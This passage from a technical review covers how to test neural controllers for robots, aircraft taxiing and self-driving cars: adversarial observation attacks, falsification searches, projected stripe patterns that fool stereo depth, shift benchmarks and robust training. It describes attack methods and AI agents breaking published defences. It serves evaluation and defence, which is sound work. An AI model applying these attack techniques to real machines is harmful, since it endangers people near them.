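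$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $\pi(a\mid\hat a)$ is the probability that the controller chooses action $a$, and $p$ describes how the machine responds. Testers only need to run the controller, not know its parameters. An exact solution would be the worst possible attack within the size limit. A trained network only approximates it, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

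They attacked controllers for four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs. For comparison, it includes results for random noise, an attack that searches for the largest immediate change in the controller's action, and the strongest of the earlier attacks they tested.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attack |
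|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The negative rewards mean that the robot moved backwards. A tester who tried only random noise on Ant would have reported a loss of less than 8%.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the network is not the only possible weak point. In a small grid world with traps, they replaced the network with an exact table of the best action for each square. An attack that shifted the agent's perceived position by one square still made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A better image network would not have helped, but a policy that used past observations avoided almost all of the harm.

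### Searching the simulator for bad conditions

Falsification searches for failures without needing an attacker. Testers list the conditions that can vary and their ranges, and a program picks a combination and runs it in the simulator. The program can choose the next combination at random, spread its choices evenly, or use the scores $\rho$ from earlier runs to concentrate on regions with many failures. Because the search varies conditions such as time of day, each failure comes with a description an engineer can use.

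Fremont and colleagues ran such a search on TaxiNet with the VerifAI toolkit. In 30-second runs, they varied the six conditions of TaxiNet's operating domain, from the time of day to the starting heading. Boeing had not told the university team which images it had used for training, so the team didn't know where to expect gaps.

The aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs. To find out why, the researchers plotted the scores against each condition. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off where the other runway crossed.

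The effect of clouds was harder to explain. Heavy cloud made tracking much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. Bright light could not be the problem, since the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, moves across it during the afternoon, and is much fainter under cloud. They then repeated the runs at different times of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is much better evidence that the shadow caused them than the original plots, because only the shadow differed between the two sets of runs.

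They also replayed the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the 10-second requirement every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the steering law.

The team retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same as before.

| Training images | Met the 10-second requirement | Left the runway |
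|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on a more varied set of images removed the failures tied to time of day and cloud, but not those at the crossing. Training on the specialised set in the last row reduced those too, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line there. This network had a higher overall pass rate than the two trained on general samples, but did worse than them over the rest of the runway.

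Adding images of a known failure to an existing training set also made the network worse. The team trained the 82% network further on its old images plus 20% new ones. It reached 85% when the new images were general, but fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

The search worked better than the repairs. When the team used earlier scores to guide it, the program took about 1,200 runs to concentrate on the crossing and the first 200 m of the runway, where the retrained networks did worst. The program searched only the conditions the team had listed, which included distance along the runway but not snow, so it could find the crossing but could not have found a failure caused by snow.

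### Attacking a controller from outside

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make such controllers unsafe. The attack built stand-in models from 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and from practice in a matching environment, then computed repeated gradient steps on those models. It had no access to the controller's parameters and never tried out candidate changes to the observations on the controller itself.

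The simulations count the steps at which the machine breaks a rule, such as leaving a corridor or speeding. For a simulated car, the largest attack raised this count from 0.1 to about 257 in runs of at most 300 steps. Recordings of a different controller doing the same task were about as useful to an attacker as recordings of the target, so keeping a network secret gives little protection once recordings of any safe controller are public.

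Task reward was a poor warning sign. As the attack on a simulated drone grew stronger, the drone's average cost rose from about 9 to 256, but its reward also rose, from 829 to 964. Total cost can also mislead. In another drone task, stronger attacks ended most runs early, which lowered the total cost even though the cost per step kept rising. A test report should therefore give the violation rate and the number of runs that ended early.

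Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Its controller received 130 numbers, of which 128 summarised the camera image and two gave measured speed and turning rate. The attack altered those numbers by up to 0.1, as an intruder in the software could, and did not try to fool the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the planned 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size and in all 20 runs without an attack.

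### Patterns in front of the camera

Stereo cameras estimate distance by matching points between a left and a right image. A near object shifts more between the two than a distant one, so the software looks for the shift $d$ with the lowest matching cost $C$. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns can disrupt this. If a pattern repeats every $p$ pixels, then at each point $x$

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+np)\quad\text{for any whole number } n$$

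Several shifts match about equally well. Suppose a striped object 30 m away shifts by 20 pixels and its stripes repeat every 5 pixels. Shifts of 25 and 15 pixels would also fit, but they imply distances of 24 m and 40 m.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking. They found the same weakness in conventional matching algorithms and AI models, with several sensors. Unnecessary hard braking endangers the vehicle behind, and overestimating the distance to an obstacle could cause a collision with it.

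Only some striped surfaces have this effect. *DepthVanish* tested a small patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 m, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 m, so the attack needed a more carefully designed pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object's surface with a camouflage texture that worked under varied light, weather and viewing angles. The texture made a complete driving system miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

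The Florida team traced the fault to the matching step, so they changed how the algorithms and models handle repeated patterns instead of only adding more training images. Other causes of depth errors would need their own fixes.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that leaves some allowed inputs untried cannot prove that a controller is robust. The true worst score may be far lower than the worst one found, and ruling that out requires a mathematical proof that covers every allowed input.

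Research on image classifiers shows that a failed attack can be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, and broke seven. Those seven had made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the harmful inputs. Rounding each pixel before it reaches the network can do this, because the output then stays the same under tiny changes to the input and jumps under larger ones. The zero slopes of the DQN policies pose the same problem.

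Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which are designed around each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then broke thirteen more published defences, even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single method worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to tune each attack by hand.

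Evaluation has improved since then, but unevenly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 broken defences and reports that researchers responded by setting up public leaderboards, which test every model within the same framework and exclude defences too obscure to evaluate reliably. Yet *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) still attributes slow progress on small perturbations partly to evaluations that lack rigour. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the defences that hold up have serious limits. For example, training a network against attacks does not protect it from kinds of change that the training left out.

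Automation has also come further than Tramèr and colleagues expected. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without human help. In the final version of their paper, *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified teaching versions. Those were 2025 models, so testers can probably automate more of the work now. However, Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 papers with public code, after a few hours' effort on each. The other papers may still be right, but outsiders will struggle to check them.

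Searches for failures in controllers have grown. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) used 2,328 learned attackers for each training method and simulated robot, where earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216. The attackers came from three families, and their settings varied because learned attacks are sensitive to them. One search took about 1,382 hours of processor time, or 58 days on one processor.

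Even so, the result depended on the family of attacks. One walking robot scored 4,434 without an attack, 3,108 under the strongest attack from one family, and only 1,603 under an attack from another. Andam and colleagues also reported the most robust controller they trained with each method, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained 21 controllers with each method and reported the median one. Neither figure measures the particular controller an operator is about to install, so that controller needs to be attacked too.

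An attack with more access to the controller is not always more effective. On the wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues also tried an attack that used the controller's internal estimate of safety cost, but it drove the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 runs. The estimate barely changed within the allowed limit, so its slope gave little guidance. A defence can also pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. In their car simulation, three controllers trained with attacks or noise broke the safety rule at most 15 times per run under random noise, compared with 48 for an undefended controller. Under the stronger attack, the same three broke it 65 to 72 times.

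When an attack finds no failures, a reviewer can ask for evidence that it was capable of finding one. One check is to raise the limit on the size of the attack's changes until any working attack would cause a failure. If the attack is allowed to replace TaxiNet's entire image and still can't move the aircraft off the line, the attack is broken. Another check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size, since a good attack should do more harm. In 3 of the 15 settings that Fan and colleagues tested, random noise did more harm than the attack.

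### Whether worst cases occur in the field

The usual reason for testing with attacks is that an attack finds a direction in which the network is fragile, and ordinary conditions may push the input the same way. Many operators will object that nobody is going to compute a worst-case change for their machine, but this reason doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

The stripe patterns support this reply. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, says such errors "can also happen naturally", for example with a fence. TaxiNet's shadow gives it only limited support, because Fremont and colleagues found the shadow by varying the time of day and did not test whether a pixel attack would have led them to it. The wheeled robot supports the objection. Even after Fan and colleagues doubled the size limit, random noise never drove it off the track, while an attack with full access to the controller did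 so in 9 of 9 runs.

The result was very different for the simulated drone, which broke its rules at about 129 steps per run with random noise of up to 0.1 per reading, and at none without noise. If its real sensors were off by that much, it would be unsafe even without an attacker. The wheeled robot's failures, by contrast, would matter most to an operator who cannot rule out an intruder in the software, or who expects changes more structured than noise, such as a shadow or a dirty lens.

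## Testing under ordinary changes in conditions

Most machines will be exposed to changed light, moved cameras and worn parts long before anyone attacks them. In a shift test, testers choose such conditions in advance and measure how well the controller performs under each one, whereas in falsification a program searches for conditions that cause a failure. A shift test is less likely to find the worst case, but it shows how fast performance falls as conditions move away from those in training.

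### Designing the test

The list of factors should come from the operating domain. For TaxiNet, that means its six listed conditions, plus anything that can change in the equipment, such as the angle of the wing camera. Testers then choose several severities for each factor, in physical units where possible. Results for a camera turned by 5, 10 and 15 degrees are more useful to an operator than results for one turned "slightly" or "strongly".

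In the first round, testers change one factor at a time and keep everything else the same, including the starting position and the random seed. If the aircraft stays on the line in the clean run but leaves it in an otherwise identical run with the camera turned by 10 degrees, the change in camera angle caused the failure.

Some effects appear only when conditions are combined. Heavy cloud hurt TaxiNet's performance in the morning but improved it in the afternoon, so a tester who varied cloud only at 8 am could have concluded that it always does harm. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Six factors with three severities each give 18 single-factor conditions, 135 pairs, and 4,096 combinations if every factor can also stay at its normal value. At 200 runs per condition, the single factors take 3,600 runs, the pairs 27,000, and the full grid more than 800,000. A practical plan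 is to test all the single factors, then the pairs that tend to occur together, such as rain and dusk.

For each condition, testers should report the success rate itself and the share of clean performance that the controller retained:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{changed}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

A controller whose success rate falls from 95% to 57% when conditions change retains 60% of its original rate. One that falls from 50% to 45% retains 90% but fails more often. The share retained measures the harm done by the change, so the success rate itself is still needed to judge whether the controller is good enough to use.

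### Seven factors, ten robot controllers

Many recent robot arms are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models, varying seven factors one at a time. The models were OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. On the unmodified tasks, their success rates ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%.

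| Factor | What changed | Average loss (points) | Success, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance up to doubled, position around the scene, angle by 2° to 10° | 62 | 0.3% to 66.4% |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles | 60 | 4.1% to 50.3% |
| Image noise | Three kinds of blur, fog, textured glass | 40 | 12.2% to 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 30 | 31.6% to 77.1% |
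| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 30 | 4.4% to 91.6% |
| Instruction | Rewording by a language model | 25 | 26.8% to 83.6% |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 23 | 14.5% to 92.5% |

Fei and colleagues summarize this as a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes to the camera or the starting pose, but the drop varied widely between models. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Four of the ten models still succeeded in 58% to 66% of runs with a moved camera. Some of the camera changes were also larger than "modest" suggests, moving the camera up to twice as far away or swinging it around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees.

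The models that performed best with a moved camera generally had a second camera on the robot's wrist. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT allow a fairly direct comparison. The version with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of these runs, and the version without one succeeded in 16.8%. But the test moved only the camera that views the whole scene, so the higher score depends on a wrist camera that stayed where it had been in training.

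Adding objects to the table reduced success only slightly for five of the models, but success dropped sharply when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target would be.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition. If two changes reduced success independently, the share of clean success retained under both would be the product of the shares retained under each. For example, the model retained 61% of its clean success with a moved camera and 79% with image noise, so independence would predict about 49% with both. The measured share was consistently lower than this product across the pairs tested. Multiplying single-factor results will therefore tend to overestimate success under combined changes.

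### A good score for a bad reason

Rewording the instruction did less harm than almost any other change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Fei and colleagues doubted that this showed a good grasp of language, so they ran two further tests.

Researchers first deleted the instruction given to OpenVLA-OFT. The model did about as well without it on tasks that involve picking out an object, and its success rate fell clearly only on long tasks with several steps. They then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, for instance tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot made the movements for the original task.

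A controller that ignores an input will pass every test that varies that input without changing the correct action. Testers therefore also need to check that performance gets worse when they remove the input, and that the controller acts differently when they alter the input so that a different action becomes correct.

The paper's abstract overstates the result for the group as a whole when it describes models as ignoring instructions completely. Performance on the long tasks fell without an instruction, and the original OpenVLA lost nearly 50 points when the instructions were only reworded.

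### Why clean scores cannot rank robustness

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test on the same 40 tasks, with 22 changes in conditions. Ten affect the images, four the instruction, three the robot's measurements of its own position, three the commands sent to the motors, and two the objects in the scene. Each change has three severities with fixed settings. For example, commands arrive 1, 3 or 5 steps late, and the camera turns by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees. Fei and colleagues graded difficulty by how many of four models solved a task, which an operator cannot relate to a physical fault such as a camera mount that has slipped by 10 degrees.

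With five random seeds per task, each model made

$$40 \times 22 \times 3 \times 5 = 13{,}200$$

runs under changed conditions. Each had a clean counterpart with the same task, seed and starting state, and there were 200 of these clean runs per model.

| Model | Clean success | Success under changes | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
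| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

CogACT did almost 9 points better than AVA-VLA under changed conditions, though a buyer who went by clean scores would choose AVA-VLA. AVA-VLA's lead on the clean test was only two runs out of 200, which could easily be luck, so that test didn't really rank them.

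Clean scores have some value, since the models that scored best and worst on clean runs also scored best and worst under changes. But five of the seven models scored between 94% and 97% on clean runs, and the same five ranged from 49.7% to 62.7% under changes. When nearly every clean run succeeds, there are too few failures to tell good controllers apart, and a controller that has memorised positions can score as well as one that locates the object.

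The averages also hide large differences. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5% of its clean success at the mildest setting, 28.6% at the middle one and 2.2% at the strongest, while TBD-VLA retained about 68% at all three. Testing only the mildest setting would have missed most of the gap between them. Delayed commands reduced every model's success, and at the longest delay the seven models retained between 15.7% and 44.5% of their clean success.

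When Chen and colleagues added a single irrelevant clause to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.5% of its clean success rate. The same model had managed the object tasks without any instruction, and had lost little when Fei and colleagues padded its instructions with irrelevant context. One possible explanation is that it makes little use of the text's meaning but is sensitive to unfamiliar formats. Because two tests of "irrelevant text" gave opposite results, a test report needs to include the exact wording.

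An overall score also depends on how the testers weight the conditions. Chen and colleagues gave all 22 changes equal weight, which makes image changes count for almost half. An operator can replace this with an average that fits the site,

$$s_{\text{site}} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate in condition $i$ and $w_i$ is how often that condition occurs. A warehouse with steady lighting and a slow network would put most of the weight on delay. The formula covers only conditions that somebody tested, and Chen and colleagues tested no combinations. With their settings, all pairs of changes would have taken more than 400,000 runs per model.

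### Worse behaviour in runs that succeed

Both benchmarks count a run as a success if the objects end up in the right place. In *Is Success All You Need?* (October 2026), Higham, Izzo and colleagues examined how the robot gets them there. They ran three models on the LIBERO-Plus changes, kept only the successful runs, and measured how long the robot took, how much its gripper opened and closed, how far it moved, and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). High jerk means abrupt movement and puts stress on the arm.

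On one set of tasks, new background textures lowered π0.5's success rate only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its successful runs took 10% longer and the gripper moved 26% more. In one run with a moved camera, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the task, which counted as an ordinary success.

Two models with nearly the same success rate can also behave very differently. The table compares two such models on the same tasks with a moved camera, and shows changes in behaviour relative to each model's own clean runs.

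| Model | Success | Duration | Average jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

Across all the conditions, success tended to fall more when behaviour changed more, but the link was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.56 for gripper movement, where 1 would be perfect). The true change in behaviour may be larger than these figures suggest. Higham and colleagues point out that a change in conditions may turn clumsy recoveries into failures, and the comparison excludes failed runs.

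These robots are simulated, and extra gripper movement does not prove that anything fell. The results still matter to an approver because a robot can finish its task and still violate a safety property. If the property is that the robot never drops a bowl, the run with the dropped bowl violated it. Testers should therefore score the safety property directly and record the margin by which it holds, as Fremont and colleagues did with $\rho$, because that margin can shrink for a long time before the pass rate changes.

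### Policies that tolerate a moved camera

Developers have responded quickly to the camera results, and several methods from 2026 bring large gains. Huang, Wei and colleagues, for example, trained a model on pairs of images that show the same moment from two camera positions. The robot and the objects are in the same state in both images, so the right action is the same. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) they add a penalty for any disagreement:

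$$\text{loss} = \text{error against the demonstrated action} + \lambda\,\|v_{\text{moved}} - v_{\text{original}}\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction for each image and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They tested on the camera changes from LIBERO-Plus and blacked out the wrist camera so the model could not rely on an unchanged view.

| Training | Success, original camera | Success, moved camera |
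|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Image pairs, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Image pairs with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied camera positions, and the penalty added about 7 points. On a real robot, with camera positions not used in training, the penalty raised the number of successful runs from 48 to 67 out of 90.

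In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a network that predicts the robot's movement as seen from the camera and separately estimates how the camera is turned relative to the robot. A fixed formula then converts the movement into the robot's coordinates. The researchers turned real cameras by up to 15 degrees and ran each model 300 times at each angle, across five household tasks.

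| Camera turned by | π0: success | π0: retained | With the new method: success | With the new method: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 100% | 79.0% | 100% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 84% | 68.0% | 86% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 62% | 55.3% | 70% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 25% | 29.3% | 37% |

The new method was better at every angle. At 5 degrees, though, both methods kept almost the same share of their normal success rate, so nearly all of the new method's gain there came from its higher success rate with the camera in its normal place. At 15 degrees, it nearly doubled the success rate but still failed in 7 out of 10 runs.

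A third option is to leave the controller unchanged and correct the images it receives. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used a separate network to redraw each image as the training camera would have captured it. When the scene camera was moved, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 69.9% to 94.5%. The method requires knowing where the old and new cameras are. Redrawing two views takes about 37 milliseconds, which is short compared with the typical tenth of a second between decisions, but late commands hurt every model's performance in LIBERO-MOR, so the retest should include delay.

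### Does a fix for one factor help with others?

The evidence so far suggests that training a controller on some kinds of variation helps it only a little, and not reliably, with other kinds. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs that varied six kinds of conditions but not the arm's starting pose. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

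A fix that works when one camera is moved may not work when another is. Heo and colleagues also tested GeoAwareVLA, a rival method that gives the controller features describing the scene in three dimensions. On long tasks, it succeeded in 82.9% of runs with the scene camera moved but 5.2% with the wrist camera moved. They suspect that its spatial representation had become tied to the wrist camera, but they did not test this directly. Their own method succeeded in 88.6% of runs in both cases.

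Even different movements of the same camera can need separate training. Huang, Wei and colleagues left part of the range of camera positions out of training. Their penalty still helped with unseen distances, rotations and sideways positions, but at an unseen height it made the model worse than the same training without it. They do not claim that it helps with changes in lighting or cluttered scenes.

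Heo and colleagues retrained π0.5 with varied camera views on one of ten tasks, and it became worse at handling new views on the other nine. Testers therefore need to repeat the whole shift test after any fix, including the factors the fix was not meant to affect.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

Closed lanes are an ordinary change in conditions, and they have caused repeated trouble for Waymo's driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped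 freeway rides in every city that had them, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Similar incidents had happened in May, and Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over how they handled closed lanes and their failure to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

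According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this and was still working on a remedy. The public accounts do not establish the cause. A network may have missed the cones, a map may have been out of date, or the planning software may have recognised the closure and handled it badly. Retraining the network would help only if it had missed the cones.

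The incident is better evidence about testing than about neural networks. Waymo knew after May that closures were a factor, yet its cars still entered one after the company had taken corrective action. A single "road closure" entry covers many situations, so testers would have to vary the markers (cones, barriers or only a sign), where the closure begins, whether it is day or night, and whether police are directing traffic. Closed lanes make up so little of all driving that failures there would hardly affect Waymo's average record per mile.

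### Factors missing from the list

A shift test covers only the factors its designers listed. LIBERO-Plus has seven factors and more than 10,000 test tasks, but none of them delays the robot's commands, so a developer who relied on it would not have learned how much delay reduces performance. It also never moves the wrist camera, although Heo and colleagues found that shifting that camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate.

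Incident reports, maintenance logs and conversations with the machine's operators can add factors to the list. The test results give no information about factors that are still missing from it.

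## Retraining the controller and testing whether it helped

Training a controller on its failures does not always make it reliable enough to run without a monitor or fallback outside the model. Even the best retrained TaxiNet failed one run in seven. More systematic methods exist, but an approver still needs to know whether a controller that resists the old attacks will also resist new ones.

### Training on attacks and in varied simulators

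Adversarial training runs an attack at every step of training. The program searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the cost most within the size limit, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the cost on the altered input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their more resistant digit classifier in this way.

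Randomising the simulator needs no attacker. Before each practice run, the program draws new conditions $\xi$, such as friction, mass, lighting or camera position. The controller $\pi$ learns to earn a high average reward $R$ over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\,[R(\pi,\xi)]$$

The robot policies that learned to tolerate a moved camera were trained in much the same way. Because the training objective is an average, rare conditions have little influence. For example, retraining TaxiNet on a random sample of conditions did not remove its failures at the crossing runway.

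Replacing the average over $\xi$ with the minimum would make the objective depend only on the worst case. A second trained model can then choose the disturbances, for example by pushing the simulated robot at each step. Schott and colleagues note that attackers limited to a few physical parameters often produce more plausible changes than those that choose a new disturbance at every step.

### Why adversarial training worked poorly in control

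Early adversarial training for controllers mixed attacked observations into their training experience. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that this often made controllers worse. A controller for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, earned a reward of about 4,620 after ordinary training, but −11 after training with attacks on half the steps, even without attacks during testing. In the video game Pong, the same method cut the score without attacks from 21 to 10, and the controller still lost every point under attack.

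Retraining a controller under attack is difficult partly because the controller learns from the situations its own actions lead to. An attack that keeps making a robot fall also keeps it from practising walking. Schott and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which strong attacks can leave the controller nothing to learn from and weak ones produce little robustness.

The right action can also depend on how reliable the controller's sensors are. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, where the short, narrow one is better in clear weather and the longer, wide one is better in fog. Image classification differs because the correct label for a picture of a 3 stays the same when the picture is altered.

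Even when training is stable, training on data collected under attack may not help by itself. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separately tested the parts of a defence that assumes the worst case both when it learns and when it acts. A controller that learned in the usual way from data collected under attack did about as well as one given standard training.

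### Limiting how far the output can move

Zhang and colleagues started again from a mathematical description of the problem, the state-adversarial decision process. The machine is in a true state $s$, but an adversary shows the controller a false state $\hat s$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$, for example all positions within 10 cm of the true one. The controller chooses its action from $\hat s$, and the machine then moves from $s$. For a fixed controller $\pi$, the value $V$ of each state under the worst adversary satisfies

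$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $p$ describes how the machine responds, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In a small problem, a program can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

Finding the best controller is harder. Without an adversary, some controller that never acts at random is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this isn't always true when an adversary can falsify the state. In their three-state example, the adversary swaps the states the controller sees, so the normally optimal controller always acts wrongly and gets no reward, while a controller that ignores the state and acts at random gets some. In some problems with an adversary, no controller is best in every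 state, so designers have to decide which states matter more.

They also prove a limit on the damage. If $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi$ the value under the worst one, then

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the false state changes the probabilities of the actions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The constant is

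$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about $19{,}800\,r_{\max}$. The loss can never exceed $200\,r_{\max}$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $D$ stays below about 0.01. It is a good reason to keep the output steady, but an approver could seldom use it as a guarantee.

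The practical method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a controller that outputs a continuous action, such as a steering angle, it has the form

$$\text{loss}=\text{ordinary loss}+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\|$$

where $\kappa$ sets its weight. For each state in the practice runs, the program looks for the allowed false reading that changes the action most, and training then shrinks that change. The search needs some random noise to get started, or a mathematical upper bound in place of the search, because a plain gradient gives no direction at the true state.

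The table compares three ways of training the same simulated robots. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Attacks in half of training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

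Under attack, the Humanoid controller kept 92% of the reward it earned without an attack, but the Hopper controller kept only 40%. In Pong, a version of the penalty that protects the highest-rated action kept the score at a perfect 21 when each pixel could change by one grey level.

The measured reward depends on the attack. One of the five attacks searches for the largest change in the action, which is the quantity the penalty limits. Under that attack, the penalty-trained Hopper earned a reward of 2,997, more than twice what it earned under the strongest attack. A developer who tested only with that attack would have reported that the robot was much safer than it was.

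### Small errors that last

The simplified aircraft that removes a tenth of its estimated offset at each step shows what the penalty can miss. If it removes a fraction $k$ instead, and the network overestimates the offset by $b$ metres, the offset $e$ develops as

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,(e_t+b)$$

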